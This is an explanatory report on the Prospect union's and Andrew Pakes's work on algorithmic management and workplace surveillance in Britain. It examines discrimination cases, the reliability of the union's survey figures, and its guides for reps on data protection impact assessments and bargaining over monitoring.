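# Andrew Pakes and the Prospect union's research on AI, algorithmic management and workplace surveillance

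## Prospect, Andrew Pakes and the risks they saw in automated management

Prospect is a British trade union for engineers, scientists, managers and technical specialists in the public and private sectors. In about 2020 it began to examine how employers use data and software to manage people. It surveyed workers about monitoring, published guides for union reps (members who represent colleagues to the employer) and campaigned for new laws. Andrew Pakes led this work, first as research director and later also as deputy general secretary, before he became the Labour and Co-operative MP for Peterborough in July 2024.

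Prospect was concerned about algorithmic management and digital monitoring. Algorithmic management means using software to do managers' work, such as allocating tasks, setting targets, rating performance or sifting applicants. Digital monitoring means collecting data on workers through devices or software, such as webcams, keystroke logs, location trackers or wearables. A firm can have one without the other. For example, a program that assigns shifts by rota needs very little data about workers. Prospect's case is mostly about firms that have both.

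### The union and its research director

Prospect had over 155,000 members in 2023, according to Pakes's speaker biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2023* (2023). Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union* put the figure above 160,000 by September 2026. That agreement lets Prospect speak directly to Meta's 5,000 UK staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November 2026 to let the union recruit at its UK offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. These agreements give the union access to staff but not a right to bargain.

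Some Prospect members build the technology that worries other members. The union's *Digital technology* (2021), a guide for reps, gives examples including Met Office staff who develop AI for weather forecasting, researchers at BT's Adastral Park laboratories, and data scientists at the Office for National Statistics who use machine learning to audit greenery in street photographs. A telecoms member quoted in the guide said that office software already showed when an employee had logged in or gone "away", and that newer products captured far more.

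Pakes was president of the National Union of Students from 1998 to 2000 and worked in public affairs before joining Prospect. He signed an article as its research director in February 2020 and a blog post as communications and research director that September. By 2023 he was deputy general secretary and still held the research post. By then he also sat on the OECD's expert panel on AI and on the AI working group of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.

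It is only partly clear how much of the work was Pakes's own. He wrote the signed articles and gave statements to the press, such as a warning in Bectu's *No review of AI legislation can be effective without proper consultation* that AI could worsen prejudice in recruitment and discipline. (Bectu is the part of Prospect for media and entertainment workers.) The 2021 guide has no named author. It gives Pakes as the email contact for questions, and its acknowledgements list many outsiders, including the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Jeremias Adams-Prassl. Other people ran the union's court cases. Mike Clancy, general secretary since 2012, often speaks for Prospect on these issues, and the government appointed him to an advisory panel in January 2026 (Bectu, *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel*, 2026).

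### From a schedule to a performance review

In one case that members brought to the union during the pandemic, an employer had introduced task allocation software that set average times for tasks and monitored time "on the job". Staff wanted to know who could see the data and whether it would be used in performance management.

Prospect gives the case only a few lines, so an invented example may help. Software sends a technician to a repair that takes 40 minutes on average. This is algorithmic management, because a supervisor used to make that choice. Her phone logs when she arrives and leaves, which is digital monitoring. She takes 65 minutes because the equipment cabinet is locked and she has to wait for a key. At this stage the number is harmless and even useful, because the scheduling system uses it to work out when she will be free.

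Six months later, her manager prepares the annual reviews and opens a screen that ranks technicians by how their times compare with the average. It places her near the bottom. The firm has put data it was already collecting to a new use, and nothing prompted her to notice because her phone worked as it always had.

Prospect reported that it had real cases of this kind, in which data from productivity software had appeared in performance reviews though the employer had not consulted staff or the union. It did not name the employers or say how many cases there were, so its account shows that this happens but not how often. A supplier's marketing provides similar evidence. Crown Workforce Management, whose system the Ministry of Defence uses to record attendance, advertises that its software can "automatically" open disciplinary procedures based on attendance patterns. This does not establish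 whether the ministry ever switched that feature on.

The UK GDPR, the general data protection law that Britain kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended, governs what the technician's employer may do with the log. If the use is high-risk, the employer must first assess the risks and safeguards in a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA). The regulator in these years was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). If the system had cut her bonus with no meaningful human involvement, that would have been a solely automated decision, to which special rules apply. In 2021, as Prospect explained them, the rules required an employer to tell workers about such processing and to have a human review the decision on request. But in the story a manager read the ranking and then wrote her review. Whether the rules cover her case therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful", because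 even a manager who copies a ranking into a form has been involved in some sense.

Collective bargaining is the negotiation of pay and conditions between an employer and a union that it recognises. The technician's union might use it to win a technology agreement, which sets out how the employer will introduce, use and review new technology. A clause in the agreement could allow the employer to use task times only for scheduling. A right to disconnect would protect her from having to answer work messages or being monitored outside working hours.

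Task software can also fail for practical reasons. The Animal and Plant Health Agency, a government body, introduced a program that told field staff which farms to visit and in what order, which they had always decided for themselves. The Prospect branch feared the program would also be used to monitor staff performance. The agency abandoned it because the staff planned their visits more efficiently than the program did.

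### Five risks

Prospect traced the harm to employers collecting more data about more aspects of work and workers, and automating judgements that people once made. The data makes this automation possible, and because automated systems can process more data than people could read, employers have a reason to collect more of it.

The 2021 guide derives five risks from this. Privacy covers dignity, surveillance, and the buying and selling of data. Accuracy concerns how competently managers record, select and interpret data; the 65 minutes were measured correctly but were misleading as a measure of speed. Accountability concerns scoring systems that nobody can explain or that no human oversees. Fairness includes legality, since a score can disadvantage one group of workers and so breach equality law. Wellbeing covers management that feels inflexible because so few people are involved in it, and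 the stress of a faster pace of work.

The risks overlap in practice. The global union federation UNI reported on a bank that appraised call-centre staff with software for measuring tone of voice and mood. The software did not work properly on women's voices and marked down ethnic minority accents, so an accuracy problem became a fairness problem when the bank used the scores in appraisals. Prospect was relaying UNI's account and the bank is unnamed, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as proof.

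Fixing every error in an employer's system would address only part of the union's complaint. Better data would have helped the call-centre staff, and a note about the locked cabinet would have helped the technician. But even perfectly accurate task times could harm wellbeing by driving people to work too fast, and might do so more effectively than inaccurate ones.

### Data as a front line

Pakes's own contribution was to argue that all this belonged at the centre of union business. In his February 2020 article, *Why Big Data is becoming the front line in the battle*, he contrasted the public alarm over facial recognition in the street with the near silence about monitoring at work. He had broadened the claim by the end of 2021. In *Whose data is it anyway?*, Pakes (2021) called data "the new frontline in workers' rights" and wrote that technology now had the power to hire, manage, reward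 and finally fire people, "often with little or no human accountability". This is a reasonable description of what the products can do, but the "often" is harder to support, since he gave figures for how many people employers monitor and none for how many they dismiss by software.

In *Collective voices on data*, Pakes (2020) observed that most discussion of data is about protecting individual privacy. He contrasted this with the example of Bayard Rustin, the American union and civil rights organiser behind the 1963 March on Washington, which demanded jobs as well as freedom. On this view, equality includes economic rights, and a debate confined to privacy will miss how the use of data affects people's jobs.

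Task allocation shows why the distinction matters. The technician can ask for her own log and perhaps get it corrected, but she can't change the 40-minute average, which is calculated from everyone's logs and sets everyone's pace. If the average is too low, the workforce has a grievance that no one member can resolve by exercising a privacy right. Prospect made a related point about consent in its guide. An employee depends on her employer for her livelihood and may fear the consequences of refusing, so her consent to monitoring is rarely freely given, and data protection law rarely accepts it as a basis for using her data at work.

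Prospect has consistently said that it favours technology. "Prospect members are pro-technology," Pakes wrote in 2020, adding that they did not want the union to be a barrier to it. This position is to be expected from a union whose members write software, but its conduct partly supports the claim. It had negotiated the use of tracking software for some remote and public-facing jobs on safety grounds. Its guide describes approvingly how Natural Resources Wales, the Welsh environmental agency, consulted unions on a system that locates lone workers in an emergency. Prospect was also working with UNI on what Pakes called a workers' Fitbit, a tool to gather data that workers would own and could use to challenge their employers' figures. Its objections concern who controls the data and what they may do with it.

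### The black box objection

The most developed argument concerns accountability. Prospect's guide warns of scoring and prediction systems that work as "inexplicable 'black boxes'", and the objection is best read as three linked problems. First, a worker can correct a record only if she knows that it exists, and almost half the members Prospect surveyed were not confident that they knew what data their employer collected. Second, even if she knows about the record, the employer may act on something inferred from it, a danger Pakes raised in 2020, citing the scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. For example, software might use a year of task times to label a technician a "low performer". She could accept every entry in the log and still reject the label, but only if someone showed it to her. Third, she would struggle to show that a decision was mistaken without knowing which records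 and labels went into it.

The objection does not distinguish between two kinds of ignorance. Sometimes the employer knows how the score works but has not told the staff, and disclosure would fix that. In other cases the employer does not know either, because it bought the product from a supplier or because nobody can say in plain terms why the model gives the scores it does. It then has nothing useful to disclose, and must either use a score it cannot explain or do without one. Nearly all of Prospect's examples from its own workplaces are of secrecy, though the phrase "black box" suggests the harder problem of a score that the employer cannot explain.

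A faulty scoring rule can harm more people than a prejudiced supervisor, because it applies to everyone assessed under it rather than to one team. The Home Office's promotion test is a good example, and it involved no AI. Prospect conceded that rule-governed processes can make decisions more accurate and consistent. The Home Office made a similar case for its test, defending it as "systematic and transparent", according to Thompsons Solicitors, who acted for staff who had failed it. Human managers' decisions can also be opaque, since a supervisor who has decided that someone is slow may never say why, and may not know.

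### Two discrimination cases

In its guide, Prospect cited that test and a recruitment test at the Government Legal Service as evidence that automated systems had already treated people unlawfully.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017) sets out the recruitment case. The service, which employs lawyers for the government, received several thousand applications a year for about 35 trainee places and began its selection with an online multiple-choice test of judgement. Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, asked in 2015 to give short written answers instead, but the service refused. She scored 12, apparently out of 22, and the pass mark was 14. An employment tribunal decided in 2016 that the service had discriminated against her, awarded her £860 and recommended an apology. The appeal tribunal upheld the decision in 2017.

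Prospect called the test an "automatic decision-making process". That is a fair description of the marking, since each question had a right answer and a computer could mark it without human judgement. However, the judgment contains no mention of AI. The multiple-choice format put Brookes at a disadvantage, not the computer, since a clerk with the same answer key would also have given her 12. Automation was part of the employer's defence, because its witnesses argued that written answers would require subjective human judgement. The tribunal accepted that written answers might introduce some subjectivity but still found the refusal disproportionate.

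The tribunal thought it "not really possible to say with any degree of certainty" why Brookes failed. It inferred the reason from the evidence about her, the fact that only one of the few candidates who declared autism or Asperger's had passed, and the lack of any other explanation. Prospect later had a similar case of its own. Bectu's *Member wins compensation for disability discrimination* (2019) describes how a member with Asperger's failed an online judgement test for a post at the Ministry of Defence and won compensation in a settlement.

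The Home Office case is larger, but Prospect's guide confuses two separate pieces of litigation. It says the union won a settlement in 2019 for a member who, an employment tribunal "ruled", had suffered indirect discrimination by race and age. The guide cites *Essop & Others v Home Office landmark indirect race and age discrimination* (2019) by Garden Court Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the claimants, which describes the two separately. A tribunal did rule against the Home Office in 2012, in a claim by a Prospect member named Graham Dean. Some 50 colleagues then brought claims known as *Essop*, most of them through the civil service union PCS. The Home Office settled these for £1,078,000 in February 2019, three days into the hearing and without admitting liability, so no tribunal decided them. Prospect's *Seven-year legal battle brings discrimination victory for dozens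 of civil servants* had described the two separately, and Pakes's article correctly dated the ruling to 2012. The error matters little to the underlying point, because a tribunal did find the test discriminatory.

The Home Office required the test for promotion to certain grades from 2007 to 2013. It was an online assessment of general skills, at first accompanied by a role play. The legal accounts don't mention AI here either. A 2010 study found that the pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and that of candidates over 35 was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones, according to Devereux Chambers' *Indirect discrimination goes back to its roots*. So if half the white candidates had passed, about a fifth of the minority candidates would have. Such a gap would occur by chance about once in a thousand times, and nobody has found its cause.

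The Home Office relied on that ignorance in its defence, arguing that the claimants had to prove why their groups did worse. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court did not, as explained in its press summary of *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). In indirect discrimination, an employer applies the same requirement to everyone, the requirement puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the individual suffers that disadvantage. Statistics can establish this, and the law has never also required proof of why the group does worse. The employer can still show that the requirement is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, or that a particular candidate failed for an unconnected reason, such as not finishing the test.

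The last step of the black box argument therefore fails, because the *Essop* claimants could challenge the test without ever learning why it went against them. By the same reasoning, a worker whose group does badly under a machine-learning score would need figures on outcomes rather than an analysis of the model. Employers usually hold those figures. In *Essop* they came from the Home Office's own diversity data and a report it had commissioned. Another internal report, which found that the department had never validated the test, reached the claimants on the last working day before the hearing, seven years after they had begun their claims.

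The route is also open only to people whose disadvantage is linked to a characteristic that equality law protects, such as race, age or disability. The technician who waited for a key has no statistics showing such a link. To contest her ranking, she needs the log, the average and the rule that combined them, and someone at the firm who can explain it.

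## What Prospect's surveys found and how far they can be trusted

Prospect surveyed its own members, sometimes along with non-members in the same trades, and paid the polling companies YouGov and Opinium to survey workers in general. The member surveys are a good guide to what the union's engineers and civil servants think. They can't show how common monitoring is in Britain, because Prospect's members are not typical of the workforce, but the commissioned polls can give at least a rough estimate.

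The questions also differed in whether people reported actual monitoring by their employer or said how they would feel about being monitored. Most of Prospect's highest percentages come from the hypothetical questions.

### Surveys of members and technology workers

In February 2020 Prospect published a survey of over 7,500 people. Nearly half (48%) were not confident that they knew what data their employer collected about them, and 34% doubted that it would use the data appropriately. Prospect's *Union reveals that half of workers don’t know what data their boss* (2020) describes the respondents only as "workers" and applies the result to "half of us", but Pakes, writing that month, called them "over 7,000 of our members". His description is probably more accurate, because he also said they worked in specialist, technical and professional jobs, where Prospect recruits.

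With so many respondents, sampling error is only about one percentage point. But a large sample does not correct for who chose to answer, and Prospect's announcement gives no response rate. The result also measures how confident respondents were that they knew what their employers collected, rather than how much their employers monitored them. Someone whose employer collects almost nothing could truthfully say they were not confident.

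In a national Opinium poll in May 2023, one in three workers were not confident they knew what data their employer collected, according to Computer Weekly's *Workers ‘deeply uncomfortable’ with digital surveillance at work*. That is well below the 48% among Prospect's members. Prospect's members may be more worried than other workers, or the difference may come from the three years between the surveys or the wording of the questions.

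The union's surveys of technology workers are much smaller. In the summer of 2022 it surveyed 376 members and non-members. One in five said they were monitored, and only 11% were "very sure" what data their employer collected and why (Prospect, 2022). In August 2025 it surveyed just over 250 technology workers, mostly members, and 30% agreed that their employer used surveillance tools to monitor their activity or attendance. The difference is not reliable evidence of a rise, because the two surveys drew on different mixes of members and non-members and may have worded the question differently. Prospect's *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025* (2025) also cautions that its sample was small and contained too few people from small firms.

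The latest survey of the whole membership ran in February and March 2026 and drew 5,821 responses. Prospect's *Work, equality & employment rights* (2026) reports that, when asked about AI at work, 18% of respondents cited a lack of transparency, 22% unclear guidelines and 4% reduced control over their work. In IT and telecoms, about 20% reported unfair or shifting performance expectations. The low figure for reduced control is weak evidence against the union's warnings about algorithmic management, because members most commonly used AI to generate text, which people can do without being managed by software.

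### Discomfort with monitoring

YouGov questioned 1,800 people online for Prospect in September 2020. In the survey, 66% said they would be uncomfortable with keystroke monitoring and 80% with camera monitoring while working remotely. Bectu's *Workers are not prepared for the future of working from home* (2020) puts the figure for wearable trackers at 74%, but press reports, including Tonight's *Productivity tool or intrusion?* (2020), put it at 76%.

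Most respondents were reacting to technologies that were new to them. Only 32% had heard of keystroke and camera monitoring, and only 26% had heard of tracking with wearables. Pakes (2020) reported in *Finding the off switch* that, once the technologies had been explained, two-thirds were concerned about their use in people's homes. These answers suggest that employers would meet resistance if they introduced the tools, but do not show how many employers had already done so.

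The same article gives higher figures for remote workers only, which don't contradict the others: 75% for keystrokes, 85% for cameras and 83% for wearables. Verdict made a more serious mistake by presenting the poll as evidence of Prospect members' concerns, when YouGov had polled workers in general.

Prospect's announcement left out the awkward result that, according to Tonight, almost half the respondents thought monitoring software would improve their productivity. It did report that 48% expected the software to damage their relationship with their manager. It also reported that 32% of remote workers would be more comfortable with monitoring if unions or worker representatives helped decide how to introduce it, though HuffPost UK gave the figure as 27%. Prospect offered this as evidence for consultation, but on either figure most remote workers did not say that union involvement would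 make them more comfortable.

Opinium asked about discomfort again in May 2023. Prospect's *Public call for government regulation of generative AI at work* (2023) gives these results:

| Practice | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable devices that track location | 71% | 15% |
| Cameras monitoring people working at home | 69% | 14% |
| Algorithms deciding whom to hire and promote | 62% | 17% |
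| Keystroke monitoring at home | 59% | 22% |

Discomfort with cameras was 11 points lower in 2023 than in 2020, too large a difference to put down to chance in samples of this size. But different companies ran the two polls and may have worded the question or the answer options differently, so the drop doesn't show that workers had grown used to cameras. About one in six respondents in 2023 said they were neither comfortable nor uncomfortable, or didn't know, and offering a middle option can reduce the number who say they are comfortable or uncomfortable.

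In the same poll, 58% wanted the government to set rules on generative AI to protect jobs, while 12% thought it should not interfere because the benefits were likely to outweigh the costs. As Prospect summarised them, each answer combined a policy with a reason for it, so a person who expected large benefits and still wanted rules had no obvious choice. Far more respondents leaned towards regulation than against it, but 12% is a poor estimate of how many are optimistic about AI.

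Computer Weekly put the sample at over 1,100 "technology workers", whereas Prospect called the respondents simply "workers". The mistake is easy to make, because Prospect's announcement describes the union as a "leading tech trade union", but it makes a poll about the whole workforce look like one about a single industry.

### The rise in monitoring during 2021

Prospect came closest to measuring how common monitoring is with a 2021 poll. *New protections needed to stop employer surveillance of remote workers* (2021) reported that 32% of workers were being monitored, up from 24% in April. Opinium conducted the poll in autumn, and Infosecurity Magazine gives its sample as 2,424 UK workers.

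Even a well-run poll's result will differ a little by chance from the figure for the whole workforce. If the sample is random, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For 32% of 2,424 people, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, or a range of roughly 30% to 34%.

A comparison between two polls has to allow for error in both. Personnel Today's *Give remote workers right to disconnect, urges union* reported that Opinium questioned 2,428 people for Prospect in April. The margin for the difference is then:

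1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68/2,424 + 0.24 × 0.76/2,428) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

The reported rise of eight points is more than three times that margin. Hellard's *Union urges ministers to give remote workers a 'right to disconnect'* gives the April sample as 2,248, perhaps because two digits were transposed, but the smaller number raises the margin only to 2.6 points. The calculation assumes that the 24% came from this April poll. That is likely, though Prospect's announcement of the poll, *Two-thirds of UK home workers back a ‘Right to Disconnect’, poll shows* (2021), does not mention monitoring.

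Polling companies usually recruit volunteers to online panels instead of sampling at random, and weight the answers to match the population. This adds error that the formula leaves out. Even if the extra error doubled the margin to five points, the rise would still be larger.

The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but increased monitoring may not explain all of it. In LabourList's *Surveillance isn’t new* (2022), Pakes pointed out that the figures count only people who know they are monitored. This suggests that the true level was higher, although some workers may have wrongly assumed that their employer was watching them. Awareness could also have changed between the polls. Most workers had not heard of keystroke monitoring in September 2020, and a year of press stories could have led more people to notice what their employer was already doing.

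The camera figure is less certain. Prospect reported that 13% of home workers were monitored by camera in the autumn, up from 5% in April, but it did not publish the number of home workers in either poll. If each poll included 600, 5% would be 30 people and 13% would be 78, and the margin of error for the 8-point rise would be 3.2 points. If each included only 100, the margin would be 7.9 points, almost as large as the rise. A sample of 2,424 workers in 2021 very probably included more than 100 people working from home, so some increase is likely, but the claim that camera monitoring "more than doubled" depends on a small number of people in April. Infosecurity Magazine gives the April figure as 6%.

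The group of people working from home also changed between the two polls. England's instruction to work from home where possible ended in July 2021, and many people went back to their offices. If those who stayed at home were already more likely to be monitored by camera, the percentage would rise even if no employer had installed a new one. Respondents may also have differed in what they counted as monitoring, and Prospect did not publish the wording of the question. A worker whose manager insists on cameras during video meetings might reasonably have said they were monitored.

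Younger workers reported more monitoring, with 48% of those aged 18 to 34 saying they were monitored and 20% saying they were monitored by camera. If a third of the sample was under 35, roughly the share in the workforce, about 24% of older workers would have reported monitoring. ITPro's *A third of UK workers are surveilled by employers* said employers were monitoring these younger workers "at home", but Prospect's figure covered monitoring at work, wherever they worked.

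Asked about using webcams to monitor remote workers, 52% of workers wanted a ban, 28% wanted heavy regulation and 8% thought employers should decide alone. Pakes later added the first two figures and told LabourList readers that 80% wanted a ban. In fact, a narrow majority wanted a ban, and 80% wanted either a ban or heavy regulation.

### Consultation and union membership

Prospect asked about consultation before it asked about monitoring. YouGov surveyed 1,797 adults in Great Britain online on 15 and 16 May 2019, and found that 58% of employees were not confident that their employer would involve them in decisions about new technology, while 34% were confident. Prospect's *Workers fear their voices are being ignored over tech* (2019) misprints the 58% as "almost one in six" instead of nearly six in ten. It gives the total sample but not the number of employees, so the margin of error for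 the employee figures is unknown.

By May 2023 the proportion who expected to have no say was 45%. The change in wording could account for much of the apparent improvement, because saying that you are "not confident" of being consulted is a weaker statement than saying that you won't be. Expectations may have been fairly realistic, since a survey by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, found that employers had consulted only 35% of employees or their representatives about new technology.

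The autumn 2021 poll also found that union members were twice as likely as non-members to be consulted about new technology. This does not show that joining a union doubles a worker's chance of being consulted, because members may be more likely to work for employers that consult more of their staff. For example, if large employers consult half their staff and small employers a tenth, regardless of union membership, and three-quarters of members but only a quarter of non-members work for large employers, then 40% of members and 20% of non-members will be consulted. This is the ratio Prospect reported, even though membership has no effect in the example.

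The link between union membership and consultation could also arise because people who take an interest in how their workplace is run are more likely both to join a union and to attend a consultation meeting. Unions may well have an effect, but an employer that negotiates with one would often consult the whole workforce, so comparing members with non-members would understate it. A better test would compare similar employers with and without a recognised union. Computer Weekly's *One in five tech workers subject to workplace surveillance* reports that non-members in the 2022 survey of technology workers were more likely to be monitored, but the same problem affects that result.

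### Why other surveys give such different figures

Other British surveys put the extent of monitoring anywhere from 19%, in a Survation poll published by the ICO (2023), to 60%, in a BritainThinks poll published by the TUC. More recent evidence comes from a 2025 Chartered Management Institute (CMI) poll of managers, reported in Security Today's *UK workplace surveillance study*, and from a survey by another large union, GMB's *Half workers worried AI will take their job* (2026).

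| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect, autumn 2021 | 2,424 UK workers | Digital monitoring at work | 32% |
| TUC, December 2021 | 2,209 workers in England and Wales | Any surveillance or monitoring in their current or most recent job | 60% |
| ICO, August 2023 | 1,012 UK adults | Any of nine kinds of monitoring by a current or former employer | 19% |
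| CMI, 2025 | Over 900 managers | Whether their organisation monitors staff | 36% on-site, 32% hybrid, 30% remote |
| GMB, June 2026 | Over 5,000 workers | Bosses using AI to track them or their colleagues | 48% |

Prospect and the TUC polled samples of similar size within a few months of each other, so chance cannot explain the 28-point gap between their results. The TUC's definition was broad and included CCTV, phone calls and the monitoring of emails and files, so a shop worker with a security camera above the till could answer yes. Individual practices were much less common, with 24% of workers reporting monitoring of staff devices and 14% monitoring of phone calls. The total reached 60% because workers needed to report only one practice from a long list. That total was up from 53% in 2020, which gives some support to the upward trend in Prospect's figures.

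The ICO's figure was lower than Prospect's even though its list of monitoring included timekeeping, emails and location tracking, and it counted former employers, all of which should have raised the figure. This is partly because Survation questioned all adults, including retired people and others outside the workforce, and only 11% of those aged 55 or over said an employer had monitored them. But the figure was still only 25% among people aged 25 to 34, most of whom have jobs, against Prospect's 48% for those aged 18 to 34. Different companies ran the polls in different years, with different wording and respondents, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

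The ICO's detailed results also raise doubts about Prospect's figure for camera monitoring. Of the 19% of adults who believed an employer had monitored them, one in ten reported screenshots or webcam footage, which is about 2% of all adults. Prospect's 13% looks high by comparison, although it covered only home workers, who are the most exposed to webcams.

The CMI polled managers about their organisations. An organisation that tracks one department can count as monitoring its staff even if it doesn't monitor most of them, and large firms have more managers to take part in such a poll. K24 Digital's *Survey shows a third of companies using software to secretly monitor employees*, a republished Guardian story, reported the result as "a third of UK employers" and presented it with the ICO's figure as a sign of recent growth. The two figures can't show growth, because the ICO asked people about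 themselves. Like the CMI, the CIPD had asked about workplaces, and found that 45% of employees believed monitoring was taking place in theirs, which is an easier test to meet than being monitored personally.

GMB's 48% is the most recent figure and the hardest to interpret. Only 29% of its respondents said that their employer had introduced AI, yet 48% said that bosses were using AI to track them or their colleagues. GMB may have put the tracking question only to the 29%, which would make the result about 14% of everyone surveyed. Alternatively, many respondents may have counted ordinary monitoring software as AI. It is unclear from GMB's announcement which explanation is right.

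The figure "one in five" has also caused confusion. In its 2021 guide, Prospect cited a November 2020 YouGov survey in which one in five employers either had software for monitoring remote staff or planned to introduce it. Prospect's own "one in five" came from the 376 technology workers surveyed in 2022. Computer Weekly later reported this second figure as one in five of all workers, which a survey of technology workers could not show.

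The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, took a different approach by estimating which workers are most at risk. *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance* (2025) identified workers in jobs with little autonomy, low skill requirements and no union as the most exposed. Black workers were more likely than other ethnic groups to be in such jobs, with 26% in low-autonomy roles, 42% in low-skill roles and 73% not in a union, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Negotiating the future of work* (2025). These figures describe people's jobs, not whether their employers monitor them, so they are evidence only of likely exposure. In an earlier report, *Watching me, watching you*, IPPR acknowledged "prominent data gaps" about who is affected and how much.

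## How the guides told union reps to question and negotiate over technology

Prospect wrote two guides to help reps find out what data employers collect and bargain over how they use it. *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, dated November 2020, explains how reps can take part when an employer assesses the risks of using personal data. The digital technology guide, dated December 2021, covers these assessments more briefly and adds bargaining, campaigning and recruitment. Prospect published it on 15 February 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *Union pushes for collective bargaining around technology and data*.

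The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation, helped develop the first guide with support from the charity Trust for London. IFOW (2020) lists Pakes among the privacy specialists who worked on it, alongside the data rights consultancy AWO and the researchers Christina Colclough and Phoebe Moore.

In the 2021 guide, Prospect told reps that they did not need to be technology experts. They should ask questions and press for clear answers, and the union would find specialists for the technical points. The legal scholars Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, partly support this advice. They point out that a union can negotiate over what data an employer gathers, and for what purposes, without understanding how the software works. But they warn that untrained reps may struggle to negotiate over the software's rules.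 The employer may not understand those rules either, or may be unable to change them because a supplier owns the product. Reps can therefore follow Prospect's advice more easily when negotiating over a van tracker than over a machine-learning score.

### A DPIA from start to finish

The law requires a DPIA when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and Prospect argued that monitoring staff will very probably meet this test. It relied on official European guidance, which treats employees as vulnerable because they can seldom oppose how their employer uses their data. Its examples include door passes, sickness records that affect performance pay, and merging two databases. Using existing technology in a new way also counts, so on Prospect's reading the technician's employer needed a DPIA before turning her scheduling times into a ranking.

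Prospect overstated the law when it introduced these examples by saying that an employer must do a DPIA for new projects involving personal data. The law requires one only for high-risk projects, and a new staff phone list is very unlikely to qualify.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) begins with a description of what the employer plans to do and why. Reps can ask where the data comes from, how the employer will use it, whether another company will process it and whether it will go abroad. Prospect also told them not to accept a DPIA written by the manufacturer, because the employer is responsible for assessing its own use of the product.

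Consultation comes next in the ICO's nine-step process, before the employer decides whether the plan is necessary. Prospect told reps that under Article 35(9) of the UK GDPR an employer "shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives". (Data subjects are the people the data is about.) Prospect left out the sentence's opening words, "Where appropriate", which appear in the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The sentence also protects commercial interests, public interests and security. The ICO advice that Prospect printed on the same page does include "where appropriate".

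Pakes (2020), in *Workplace digital monitoring and surveillance*, claimed that employers must inform and consult workers "in all cases where workers' data is extracted", and Prospect repeated this in the 2021 guide. The law doesn't go that far. An employer needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only for high-risk uses, and even then it can decide that consultation is inappropriate, for example when investigating a suspected theft. It can also survey staff directly and leave the union out, since the duty is to consult workers "or" their representatives. Collins and Atkinson note that employers do not have to publish their DPIAs or share them with unions.

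A rep still has some leverage, because the ICO tells employers to seek and document people's views unless they have a good reason not to. Prospect's most useful question is why the employer decided not to consult the union. An employer with no answer has probably ignored that guidance, and workers can authorise their union to complain on their behalf.

The employer must then show that its plan is necessary and proportionate, which includes collecting no more data than it needs. It must also assess the risks to people's rights, including privacy, equality and freedom of expression. Prospect told reps to ask about risks to employees as a group, since a measure such as an average task time affects everyone. The law gives reps less help with these group risks. *The Datafied Workplace and Trade Unions in the UK* (Brand, Dencik and Murphy, 2023), which draws on interviews with officials from 15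 unions, quotes a Prospect official who saw "a gap in the ICO" over the data of groups.

For each risk, the employer considers safeguards such as collecting less data, deleting it sooner, anonymising it or choosing a different technology. It records whether it has eliminated, reduced or accepted the risk, and must consult the ICO if a high risk remains. Prospect wanted unions to have a say in how the employer signs off these decisions. It also wanted regular reviews, whereas Article 35 requires a review only "where necessary", including when the risk changes.

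### Tracking a fleet of vans

Suppose a utility company wants to put trackers in the vans that its engineers drive home. Each tracker would record the van's position every 30 seconds, day and night, and the company would keep the records for a year. It says it wants to recover stolen vans and find engineers in an emergency.

The union rep asks to see the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and works out what the company would collect. Recording a van's position every 30 seconds would produce 2,880 records a day, only 960 of them during an eight-hour shift. The other two-thirds would show where the van was in the engineer's own time. The company can't justify those records as a way of finding engineers in an emergency at work. It could justify some tracking at night to recover stolen vans, but it wouldn't need to keep old location records for that.

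The rep could propose keeping the records for a week instead of a year. She could also ask for a privacy switch that lets engineers turn the tracker off outside working hours. The company might object that a switched-off tracker won't help find a van stolen overnight. A device that starts recording only when someone reports a theft would meet both concerns.

Disciplinary use is harder to settle. Under data protection law, an employer must collect data for a specified purpose, and neither of the company's purposes involves checking how long engineers take for lunch. The rep might therefore ask for a ban on using the records for discipline. The company could reply that it shouldn't have to ignore proof that an engineer had claimed for visits she never made. The two sides might agree that managers can check the records only when other evidence already points to serious misconduct. The company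 could also refuse all these requests, because a DPIA does not give the union a veto.

Reps have good reason to worry that employers will later use technology for other purposes. A Prospect official told Brand and colleagues that managers had used surveillance, originally brought in for van security, to monitor where staff were. Officials from two other unions said that employers had given false assurances about vehicle trackers during consultation. The researchers interviewed only the union side, but these accounts are a strong argument for getting any limits in writing.

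### Why a signed consent form settles little

The company might instead ask each engineer to sign a form agreeing to the tracker. Consent is valid only if an employee gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and she can rarely give it freely when her job may depend on the answer. She must also be able to withdraw it, so the company would have to stop tracking anyone who changed their mind.

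Employers therefore usually rely on another legal basis, such as the employment contract, a legal obligation, a public task or the employer's "legitimate interests". Prospect told reps to ask which one, because an employer that relies on the wrong basis is breaking the law and could face a fine.

Collins and Atkinson contrast Britain with countries such as France and Italy, and note that English law requires neither employees' consent nor a collective agreement before an employer introduces surveillance. An employer can therefore go ahead even when workers refuse.

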